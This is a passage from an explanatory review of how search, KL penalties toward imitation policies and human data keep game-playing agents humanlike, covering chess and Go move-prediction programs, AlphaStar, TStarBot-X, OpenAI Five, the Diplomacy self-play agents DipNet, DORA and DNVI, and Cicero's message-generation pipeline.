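| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Some amount of search made every network more accurate, but search with too weak a prior made every network less accurate than the raw model. The gains were small, at most 1.1 percentage points, but well outside the margin of error. Cross-entropy also improved, so the gains in top-choice accuracy did not come at the expense of the other probabilities. For Maia 1900, cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 at c_puct 2, then rose to 1.529 at c_puct 0.5.

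The gains in strength were much larger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games between the searching version and the raw network at each setting. At some settings, the searching version won more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better than the raw network did. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, roughly the gap between Maia 1900 and its players.

That figure probably overstates the benefit of search somewhat. Both sides drew their moves at random according to their probabilities, so the raw network occasionally played a move to which it had given a very low probability, and search removes many of those moves. Jacob and colleagues also did not test the programs against people.

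### Why a little search makes a program more human

A short search can make a model both stronger and more humanlike when the model is weaker than the people it imitates. Some of the model's wrong predictions are natural-looking moves that lose material a few moves later. The search avoids these moves, as a player who looks ahead does. The penalty for departing from the model's predictions keeps the search from choosing moves that no person would consider.

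This also explains why the gain depends on the players' strength. Maia 1100 already plays about as well as its players or better, so search has little to correct, and its accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. The best c_puct is also lower for Maia 1900 than for the weaker networks, and a lower c_puct lets smaller differences in value change the choice of move. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead and are more sensitive to small advantages. To support this, they report that search helped each network even more when the network predicted the moves of players rated above its own band.

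McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, by contrast, had found that ten simulations of tree search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. More simulations made no further difference, so they left search out. Jacob and colleagues reply that this test used a standard engine's parameters. Since both teams used Maia networks, the search settings are the most likely cause of the disagreement, and the table shows that a weak prior lowers accuracy. But the largest loss in the table is 3.7 points, so the engine's settings must have weakened the prior even more or differed in some other way.

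### Allie's games against people

Later programs replaced Maia's separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how Maia-2 learns a vector for each of 11 rating categories, which changes how the network processes the same board. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes a Go counterpart, KataGo HumanSL, which takes both players' ranks and the date of the game as input.

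Allie was tested against people, unlike the programs of Jacob and colleagues. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes training Allie on 91 million fast games to predict the move, the time a person would spend on it and the result of the game. Allie's adaptive search runs more simulations where a person would think longer, averaging 50 per move. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table gives each program's performance rating against weak and strong opponents, and the average distance between its performance rating and its opponents' ratings across all levels.

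| Program | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, no search | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, 50 simulations every move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Without search, Allie was a good match for weak players but far too weak for strong ones, even though it received their rating as input. Always choosing the most probable move at a 2500 setting only raised its performance against them to 2260, so random bad moves were not the main problem. Adaptive search closed the gap, using value estimates that came only from human games. (On Lichess, a rating of 2500 is higher than that of 99.6% of players.)

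Search again improved strength much more than accuracy. Both versions with search matched 55.9% of human moves, compared with 55.7% without it, and the improvement came from predicting the moves of players rated 2300 and above. Players' comments were often positive, but many complained of blunders late in the game. The players also knew they were facing a program, so their impressions are weak evidence of how human it seemed.

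Maia-3 reached its 57.1% on the same test positions without search. Monroe and colleagues designed its network to suit the geometry of the chessboard and gave it the last eight positions of the game as input. The better network improved on Allie's accuracy by several times as much as search had. Search may therefore have helped the older models partly by compensating for a weak network, but Monroe and colleagues did not test Maia-3 with search.

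### Predicting the best players

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with search to predict the moves of the highest-rated players on Lichess. The program takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, scores each with Stockfish, and uses a small network to adjust their probabilities. The network learns from human games how much weight to give Stockfish's scores, and the program has no KL penalty.

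Carlson trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the scores. The scores reduced cross-entropy by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The full program's accuracy on players above 3000 was 68.2%, compared with 61.1% for Maia-3. The scores helped most, by 41%, where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. This fits the explanation that search supplies the calculation an imitation policy lacks.

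The chess result may partly reflect gaps in Maia-3's training data and undetected cheating. Maia-3 predicts such strong players poorly because its training data had no more games from all ratings above 2600 than from a single 100-point band lower down. But extra training on elite games without Stockfish's scores improved predictions by only about 0.5%, so missing data can't explain most of the gain from adding the scores. Carlson excluded declared bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged, which together made up 76 to 98% of the raw data above 3000. Any undetected engine users among the 105 remaining players would also make Stockfish's scores appear to predict human play well.

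The Go results avoid that problem. Carlson used KataGo HumanSL as the prior and KataGo's search for the scores. Search reduced cross-entropy by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could consult a superhuman program, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs. Jacob and colleagues found a larger effect for ordinary chess players, perhaps because the values in their search came from human games, while KataGo's reflect knowledge that amateurs don't have.

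Search therefore still helps predict moves near the top human level, but the benefit probably does not continue far beyond it. Carlson's figures imply that players rated 2800 and above chose Stockfish's top move in about 49% of positions. Maia-3 without search matched 60.6% of moves at that level in a larger sample. A program that always played Stockfish's top move would beat all of these players but predict their moves about 11 percentage points less accurately than Maia-3.

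A program could also be tuned to play slightly better than the best players while still choosing mostly human moves. KataGo can already blend its human-imitation network into its superhuman search to play in a human style. Neither Jacob and colleagues nor Carlson measured how quickly accuracy at predicting human moves falls once such a program overtakes the best people, so it is unknown how much accuracy a slightly superhuman program would lose.

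## AlphaStar: a penalty for leaving human play throughout training

Throughout several weeks of reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalized AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, for departing from human play. The chess and Go programs that search close to human play apply the penalty only after the network has finished training. AlphaStar reached the top league of human players, and in DeepMind's tests, reinforcement learning without the penalty barely improved on imitation. It is harder to tell how humanlike AlphaStar's play remained, because the team used human games to make it strong and never directly measured how closely it resembled human players.

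### Why trial and error fails in StarCraft II

Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with different units, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources for buildings, fighting units and research. Players can control hundreds of units in real time, but see only the parts of the map near their own units. They win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings.

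Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game takes thousands of actions over about ten minutes, and the reward for winning comes only at the end. Vinyals and colleagues had earlier found in *StarCraft II* (2017) that standard reinforcement learning agents reached novice level in small practice scenarios but made no significant progress on the full game.

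Suppose an agent has learned to fight reasonably well with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it has to construct the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft and then fly them well, over thousands of steps. Random exploration almost never gets that far. A half-finished attempt wastes resources and loses games, so training discourages the steps that would eventually have helped the agent win.

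StarCraft II also has no single best strategy. Strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an agent that trains only against its latest version may cycle through them while forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. One-on-one StarCraft II is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play would produce a safe policy if it converged, but these cycles prevent convergence.

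### Four uses of human games

The team first trained one policy per race to imitate human play, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ladder. They then trained these policies further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this second step raised the policy's win rate against the built-in Elite bot, the strongest bot in their tests, from 87% to 96%.

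From each replay, the team also extracted z, a summary of the player's strategy. It contains the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The imitation policy received z as an extra input in 90% of cases and a blank in the rest. This let one network learn many human strategies and play with or without a specified one.

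Reinforcement learning started from the imitation policy's weights. The imitation policy was also the fixed anchor for a KL penalty in every update.

The last use of human data was a reward for following z. In some training games, the main agents received a z drawn at random from the human replays and earned extra reward for staying close to it. Closeness was measured by edit distance for the build order (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another) and by the number of mismatches for the other items. Each of these rewards applied with a probability of 25%. In other games, the agent received no z and could choose its own strategy.

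The penalty and the z reward probably constrain different things. The penalty applies to single actions, and very few of those decide the strategy. If half of human players build aircraft in some situation and the agent never does, the divergence at that decision is about 0.69, and the penalty for it applies only once. After that, the agent has a ground army, and the anchor predicts what people with ground armies do. But an odd way of selecting units or moving the camera would incur the penalty hundreds of times in a game. So the penalty should preserve human habits of execution better than the human mix of strategies, which the z reward addresses.

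### League training

To deal with the cycles, DeepMind trained a population of agents, called the league, and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. The main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and past members of the league, facing the hardest opponents more often. DeepMind also trained main exploiters to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players.

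Human data re-entered the league through the exploiters. A main exploiter returned to the imitation policy's weights each time it added a copy of itself to the league, which it did after at most four billion steps, or about a day of training. League exploiters returned to those weights with a probability of 25%. The main agents never did, so they could move far from human play over 44 days, but they kept meeting opponents that had recently started from the imitation policy.

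### What each use of human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues retrained AlphaStar with different amounts of human data and rated the results on an internal Elo scale, where a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Use of human games | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
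| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's Very Easy bot, which scored 418 on this scale. Starting from weights trained to imitate human play made it much stronger, but almost all of that gain came from the imitation itself. Reinforcement learning from those weights added only 84 points without the penalty, compared with 464 with it. If the team's formula for league ratings also applies here, that 380-point difference means the agent trained with the penalty would win about 83% of games against the one trained without it.

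A penalty for departing from human choices makes an agent better at winning because a strategy's estimated value depends on how much the agent has practiced it. If those estimates were fixed, the penalty could only lower expected reward. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* explains that ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on whichever strategies are easiest to improve. The neglected strategies then look worse and worse, and the agent drops them. The penalty keeps them in use long enough for the agent to become good at them.

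These runs were much smaller than the full training run, with one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and no exploiters. They stopped after ten billion steps, or a little over two days at the team's reported training speed. An agent without human data might have got further in the full run's 44 days. The test opponents were early AlphaStar agents and agents trained to follow selected human strategies, which gave an advantage to agents that had met humanlike opponents in training. Because the team added the components one after another, the table doesn't show what z would have achieved without the penalty.

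In the same setup, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a substantial gain, though smaller than the gain from human data.

### Ratings against people

The agents played on Battle.net, the official online ladder, under anonymous accounts and against people who had opted in to the experiment. They saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. They received no z, so they had no instruction to play a human opening.

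| Race | Imitation policy | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The imitation policies had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players. The final agents ranked above 99.8%. They were still not clearly better than professionals. Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who worked with the team, had a rating of about 6,335. Each final rating is based on only 30 new games, and opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not study it for weaknesses.

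Like the Maia chess networks for stronger players, the imitation policies were much weaker than the best players they had learned from, whose games made up the last stage of their training. Some of that gap was avoidable, since agents in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) also learned only from recorded human games and won 90% of their games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. By the ladder's formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 730 rating points, a little under a third of the difference between the imitation policies and the final agents.

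### How much human play remained

Vinyals and colleagues wanted human data for exploration and variety. They don't report move-matching accuracy or KL divergence for the agents after reinforcement learning, so the evidence on humanlike play is indirect.

The evidence is most favorable for the way AlphaStar handled its units. The interface gave agents some abilities that people lack, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Agents did not seem to exploit these abilities, and the team attributed this to "the human prior". The penalty should have this effect because the anchor would rarely predict an action that people could not perform. But the team supports its claim with a professional's impression and offers no comparison with agents trained without the penalty.

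Action rates are weaker evidence. The final agents averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute, depending on race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players, but a hard limit kept them from going much faster. An earlier version, which DeepMind presented in January 2019, had looser limits. In matches against TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a leading professional, it averaged 277 actions per minute to MaNa's 390. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post about those matches, attributes the low rate partly to imitation, but a later clarification acknowledges that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. More tellingly, the post also reports that this version switched attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals, even though it could see all its units at once and had no need to move a camera.

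TLO wrote that the final version "doesn't feel superhuman" and was better than people in some respects and worse in others. He was mainly assessing fairness, and he was not an independent judge, since he had co-authored the paper and advised on the limits. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, he described the play before the stricter limits as "a little bit degenerate", because the agent would often favor one unit and win with a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies after the team restricted its actions. The earlier version had also started from human games, so the interface limits probably explain some of AlphaStar's more human qualities.

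Observers noticed the biggest departures from human play in AlphaStar's strategies. Diego Schwimer, a professional player known as Kelazhur who advised the team, called the final version's gameplay "unimaginably unusual" and its strategies entirely its own. MaNa also said the agent had developed strategies different from those of human players, although after losing to the earlier version in December 2018 he had described "a very human style of gameplay". DeepMind chose these comments for publication, and MaNa's two comments concern different versions. The comments are still compatible if AlphaStar carried out unfamiliar plans in a familiar way.

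Its choice of units supports the same conclusion. The Protoss imitation policy could build every unit available to its race, and the mix of units the main agents built changed during league training. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people. When Zerg played Zerg, AlphaStar built only roaches, zerglings, ravagers and queens, while human players in that match-up also frequently use hydralisks, lurkers and mutalisks. The sample is small, as the final Zerg agent played just 30 rated games against all three races. Each of the four units is a normal human choice, but AlphaStar seems to have lost the range of human play, which a penalty on single actions protects least.

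### A smaller league that lost its variety

Han and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Tencent, also tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method with far less computing power. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. They restricted it to Zerg against Zerg on one map and trained an imitation policy on 309,571 replays. They then set up a small league with the same components as AlphaStar's, including the penalty for departing from the imitation policy and the rewards for following z.

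The main agent kept getting stronger, but within a few days it settled on one of two early attacks, a rush with zerglings or a push with roaches. This happened in several repetitions, and the whole league used few types of unit. Han and colleagues suspect the cause was too little exploration. The result shows that an agent can abandon most human strategies even with both a penalty and a z reward in place. AlphaStar's method may still work at full scale, because Han and colleagues' league had fewer agents and weaker exploiters than DeepMind's, and this match-up offers less variety than a league with all three races.

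More human data restored the variety. The team trained six more imitation policies, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for specialist exploiters. A stronger penalty kept these exploiters close to their own starting policies. The exploiters then produced a much wider range of units, and the main agents trained against them were more robust. The final program, TStarBot-X, won 35 of 36 games against four players of Master or Grandmaster rank, although it played without AlphaStar's camera restriction.

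Han and colleagues also found that the penalty slowed the main agent's improvement, because it held the agent close to an imitation policy weaker than AlphaStar's. They added a penalty, applied in the first four minutes of each game, for departing from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier, and the agent improved much faster. Because that earlier version changes as training continues, the added penalty limits how quickly the agent's play changes but not how far it ends up from human play.

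Self-play can narrow an agent's strategy in simpler games as well. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent trained to play the online strategy game Generals.io, first by imitation and then by self-play. Self-play brought the largest gain against human players but made the agent overly aggressive, which opponents could exploit. The developers corrected this with extra rewards for resourceful play and a population of varied opponents, and the agent reached the top 25 on the human leaderboard.

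*TacticCraft* (2025) observes that current StarCraft II agents are trained to win and often neglect the variety and humanlike behavior that players value. It adds small modules to an existing agent, DI-Star, so that a person can ask for a style of play in ordinary language. It uses a language model to sort skilled players' replays into tactical styles. As with z, the agent follows a strategy taken from human games, but the purpose here is to give people a choice of opponent.

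### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

OpenAI Five shows how humanlike an agent can look in a complex video game when it learns by self-play instead of from recorded human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy a structure in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the program over ten months. It played 80% of its games against the current version of itself and 20% against older versions.

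In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned, but without them the rate is still 99%.

OpenAI Five used human knowledge in other ways. Its developers drew on their familiarity with the game to design a reward for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources. Scripts controlled which items each hero bought and the order in which it learned its abilities. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar made similar decisions, such as its build order, with the help of statistics from human replays. OpenAI Five also supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It therefore had an easier exploration problem than an agent that must discover a whole StarCraft strategy from wins and losses alone, and its success does not show that AlphaStar could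 have succeeded without human games.

OpenAI Five's style moved toward human play as it improved. Early versions sought large group fights and could not recover if these went badly. Later versions gave most of the resources to their strongest heroes, as people commonly do, and avoided fights when they were behind. The final version resembled human players in many broad respects, but it moved heroes around the map more often, attacked more readily with badly injured heroes, and used powerful abilities that people tend to save. Berner and colleagues base this description on players' comments and warn that the hand-designed reward probably influenced the style.

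This makes AlphaStar's resemblance to people harder to interpret. Some of it may have come from the game, which rewards certain habits in any strong player, rather than from the penalty. Separating the two would require comparing how well agents trained with and without the penalty predict human actions. DeepMind trained both kinds for its ablation but published only their playing strength.

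## Diplomacy agents trained by self-play with nothing holding them to human play

AlphaStar had one opponent and no allies, so using strategies that people found strange did not hurt it. In Diplomacy, a player has to work with some rivals to make progress against others. Between 2019 and 2021, three research groups trained Diplomacy agents by self-play without penalizing them for departing from human play. Six copies of such an agent usually beat a single outsider by a wide margin, but the training helped a single copy much less when the other six players were agents that imitate people.

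### How no-press Diplomacy works

The board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centers and one unit, an army or a fleet, per center. Players can build more units when they gain centers and have to disband some when they lose centers. Anyone who controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

Every turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units and then reveal the orders at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, only one fits in a province, and there are no dice, so an attack succeeds only if it has more support than the defense.

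*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how players in Diplomacy depend on each other. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. The two armies are equally strong, so neither gets in. If France's army in Marseille supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseille, so Germany can keep France out with Italy's help but not alone.

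Units can also support another player's units, which is the main form of cooperation in the game. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, so they signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a unit of a player they want as an ally. They also tend to join forces against whoever is ahead. Nobody won outright in about 60% of the human games collected for *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019).

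The usual way to score a draw is the sum-of-squares rule. A player with C centers receives C² divided by the sum of the squares of all players' center counts. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centers would score 61%, 24% and 15%. An outright winner scores 100%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Researchers usually test an agent by giving it one seat and filling the other six with copies of a second agent, then reversing the roles. In a game of pure skill, the better agent should score above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when it has the single seat. If both agents score below 14.3% in the single seat, they probably play in incompatible ways.

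### DipNet: less effective cooperation after self-play

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet, an imitation policy, on a collection of more than 150,000 human games. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when given the player's earlier orders for that turn, but it matched the full set of orders only 23.5% of the time. A move-matching score in Diplomacy therefore means little unless readers know whether it counts individual orders or full sets.

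The team then trained a copy by self-play for about a million steps. The reward combined supply centers gained or lost with the final result, and human data entered only through the starting weights. Anthony and colleagues later tested both versions, giving a winner 100% and splitting unfinished games equally among the survivors. The self-play version averaged 15.1% against six imitation agents, barely more than the 14.2% an imitation agent scored in the same position. An imitation agent averaged only 8.3% against six self-play agents. These results don't support the 2022 description by Bakhtin and colleagues of the self-play version as weaker among imitation agents.

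Cooperation changed more than strength did. Paquette and colleagues counted how many support orders supported another player's unit, and how many of those were effective, meaning the attack or defense would have failed without them.

| Players | Support orders given to another player | Share of those that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
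| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, DipNet supported other players more often, but that support was about half as likely to be effective. Multiplying the two columns gives about 75 effective supports for another player per 10,000 support orders before self-play and 48 after, a drop of about a third.

Unfamiliar conventions can't explain this drop, because each version played with copies of itself. Paquette and colleagues point out that simple reinforcement learning also fails to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short term by betraying the other. But the training run was short, and a longer one might have recovered some cooperation.

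### Anthony and colleagues: training against earlier versions

Anthony and colleagues also started from an imitation policy, but their self-play produced much stronger agents. In each position, their method samples candidate sets of orders for one player and likely orders for the other six. It picks the candidate with the best average outcome, and a new network is trained to imitate these choices. Half of the candidates always came from the original imitation policy, so human play kept some influence.

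The simplest version responds to the latest network, which risks the kind of cycling seen in StarCraft II. The team therefore adapted fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of everyone's past policies, into two variants. FPPI-1 trains its network to reproduce the average of all the best responses so far. FPPI-2 learns only the newest best response but picks its opponents at random from earlier versions.

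Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) describe this approach as a way to reduce drift from human conventions, although Anthony and colleagues adopted it to prevent cycling. It could help with both, since the earliest versions still played much like people.

FPPI-2 did best against other self-play agents but worst against imitation agents. It averaged 22.4% against six copies of FPPI-1, while FPPI-1 averaged 4.5% against six copies of FPPI-2. Against six copies of DipNet, an imitation agent, FPPI-1 averaged 26.4% and FPPI-2 averaged 19.4%. Anthony and colleagues consider it a drawback that FPPI-1 keeps imitating old and possibly weaker responses, but those responses were probably closer to human play.

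During training, the agents' scores against DipNet rose quickly and then leveled off, while their scores against a mixture of self-play agents kept improving. The later training mainly improved their play with agents like themselves.

### DORA: learning without human games

DORA learned Diplomacy from random starting weights. Its designers, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, faced a game in which a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn. DORA uses one network to propose actions and another to estimate each player's expected score from a position. In every turn of a self-play game, it does the following:

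1. The proposal network samples 250 actions for each player and keeps the 50 it considers most likely.
2. A search treats the turn as a small game in which the players choose from these lists and the value network scores the resulting positions. It repeatedly shifts probability toward actions that would have done better against the others' choices, until it has an approximate equilibrium.
3. The search also looks for good actions missing from the lists. It takes a promising action, changes the orders of units near a random location, and adds the best variant if it clearly improves the player's expected score.
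4. All players act according to the equilibrium, with occasional random choices from the lists.
5. An update moves the proposal network toward the equilibrium probabilities and the value network toward the equilibrium's expected score.

The target for the value of a position s is

r(s) + γ × Σ σ(a) V(s, a)

where r(s) is any immediate reward, γ is a discount on future rewards, σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of a combination of all players' actions, and V(s, a) is the estimated value of the position it leads to. Like AlphaGo Zero, DORA learns by imitating its own search, but it searches only one turn ahead and computes an equilibrium because everyone moves at once.

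The third step matters because a position can depend on a single combination of orders. In one game, France's strong position had a flaw that only two of Austria's roughly four million possible actions could exploit. Human opponents found them quickly, but an earlier version of the agent did not.

### Superhuman with two players but not with seven

Bakhtin and colleagues first trained DORA on France against Austria, a popular two-player variant with the same map and orders as the full game. DORA played 26 games against five leading players, ranked between 1st and 29th on webdiplomacy.net, who could practice against it as much as they liked. It scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. Like KataGo in Go, DORA was still exploitable. An adversary trained only to beat it won 90.5% of games.

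In the seven-player game, DORA averaged a score of 11.0% when playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search. SearchBot averaged 1.1% when playing with six DORAs. Both scores are below 14.3%, an equal one-seventh share, which suggests that the two agents play in incompatible ways. However, any agent weaker than DORA would also struggle to beat six copies of it.

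Two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed provide clearer evidence. The agent from one run averaged 7.5% against six copies of the agent from the other, which averaged 3.2% in the reverse test. Neither agent can have been far better than the other, so they had probably learned different ways of playing. This is only one pair of runs, but the result matches what Lerer and Peysakhovich found with simulated drivers.

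The comparison with the two-player result is not perfectly controlled, because the team used a smaller network for the seven-player game, which takes much more computation. The proof that their training method converges to an equilibrium also covers only an idealized form of the method, in games with two players and opposed interests. Nobody has shown that the seven-player DORA reached an exact equilibrium.

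### How one attack can have two conventions

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Italy has one in Tyrolia, and a single German army holds Munich, which borders both. France and Italy can dislodge the German army only by working together.

| | Italy supports a French move | Italy moves to Munich |
|---|---|---|
| France moves to Munich | France takes Munich | Nobody gets in |
| France supports an Italian move | Nothing happens | Italy takes Munich |

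Suppose a French and an Italian army can take Munich if one moves in and the other supports it. If both players benefit from weakening Germany, both ways of doing this are equilibria. Suppose also that in self-play the French army always moves, while people usually let the Italian army move. Copies of the agent playing both countries would take Munich. With a human partner, an agent playing France will usually collide with the Italian army, and an agent playing Italy will usually support a French attack that never comes.

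DORA's search makes such mistakes likely because it uses DORA's own proposal network to predict what the other players will do. DORA's value estimates also assume that everyone will keep playing like DORA. DORA may therefore fail to defend a border that a person would attack, because its copies would not attack there.

In the blind reviews for the 2022 study by Bakhtin and colleagues, one expert wrote that DORA gave fairly good signaling supports but misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, for instance, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another expert wrote that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

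The experts also criticized DORA's openings and tactics, including avoidable blunders when working alone, so conventions can't explain all of its problems. Some blunders may have come from positions that rarely arose in self-play. In that study's tournament, DORA averaged 13% in games with people, close to an average player's score.

### DNVI: the same method from human starting weights

Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether human data would help by training DNVI, which uses much the same method as DORA but starts both networks from weights trained on human games. They also trained DNVI-NPU ("no proposal update"), in which the original imitation policy proposes every candidate action during self-play. Its proposal network still learns from the results, but the agent uses that network only after training. The table gives the average score of a single agent playing against six copies of DipNet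 or SearchBot, with standard errors of at most 2.6 points.

| Single agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | None | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Imitation networks with search | None | 48.1% | 13.9% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
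| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

Starting from weights trained on human games helped, since DNVI did better than DORA among both kinds of opponent. But DNVI lost much of its ability to play with DipNet through self-play. Imitation networks with search averaged 48.1% among DipNets without any self-play, while DNVI scored 30.6% after 100,000 updates. Among SearchBots, self-play helped overall, probably because SearchBot makes fewer mistakes than DipNet and stronger play helps more against it.

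These scores measure compatibility with programs that are imperfect substitutes for human players. Jacob and colleagues found that searches like SearchBot's, which have no penalty for departing from human play, poorly predict expert Diplomacy players' moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2022. They retrained DORA and DNVI and measured the move-matching accuracy of each agent's policy, without search, on about 630 human games. Both agents diverged from human play as training went on. Starting from weights trained on human games therefore affected the style of play an agent settled on, but didn't keep its play human.

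DNVI-NPU drifted less, probably because it avoids a feedback loop. In DNVI, when the search stops choosing a human move, the proposal network learns to suggest it less often. Eventually the move disappears from the candidate list, and the agent stops practicing responses to it. In DNVI-NPU, the imitation policy keeps suggesting the move even if the search stops choosing it.

When the team replaced the updated proposal network with the original imitation policy in the finished agent, the agent's score among SearchBots after 50,000 updates fell from 36.3% to 25.7%. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the updated network makes the agent stronger but causes too much drift if it also guides self-play.

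Even DNVI-NPU got worse against both kinds of opponent with more training, and its best results came from stopping early. Its candidate moves were human ones, but nothing kept it choosing among them as people do. Its value network also kept learning from those choices, so it increasingly evaluated positions by how DNVI-NPU would play them.

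## Cicero: humanlike play when the players can talk

In full Diplomacy, players hold private conversations before every turn, and their agreements aren't binding. An agent has to write messages that people find sensible and give orders that fit what it has said. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent from Meta that scored well above average against people who didn't know they were playing a program. Reinforcement learning improved its judgment of positions, but it learned to write English entirely by imitation.

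### From a plan to a message

Cicero writes its messages with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained the model first on internet text and then to predict almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. A model that only imitates will produce the messages players usually send in a position, whether or not they suit the agent's plans. The team therefore gave the model an extra input called an intent, a set of orders for the sender and the recipient that the message should reflect.

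To train the model to follow intents, the team had to label each old message with the orders it implied. The orders that players later gave were unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate labeling model that predicts orders from conversations. Its training data excluded the 5% of turns most likely to contain a lie, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. On 194 hand-labeled messages, the labeling model predicted the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

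During a game, Cicero keeps updating its plan as messages come and go:

1. An imitation policy reads the board and Cicero's conversation with one other player, and gives probabilities for both players' orders.
2. With that policy as its anchor, the piKL search predicts what the other player will do. Cicero runs a separate search for each of the six players, because nobody can react to a deal made in a conversation they haven't seen.
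3. Cicero combines the six predictions and chooses the orders a with the highest u(a) + lambda × ln anchor(a), where u(a) is its expected score and lambda is 0.003.
4. From the orders that the recipient might plausibly give and a person might plausibly propose, Cicero picks those that would help it most. Together with its own orders, these form the intent.
5. The language model writes messages to match the intent, and filters discard the bad ones.

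The lambda in step 3 gives Cicero a lot of freedom to depart from human play. It will choose orders that people play a hundredth as often as the alternative if they raise its expected score by 1.4 percentage points (0.003 × ln 100). When it predicts other players' moves, it uses a range of lambdas from 0.001 to 0.3, adjusted for how uncertain the position is. So Cicero generally predicts that other players will stay closer to human habits than it does.

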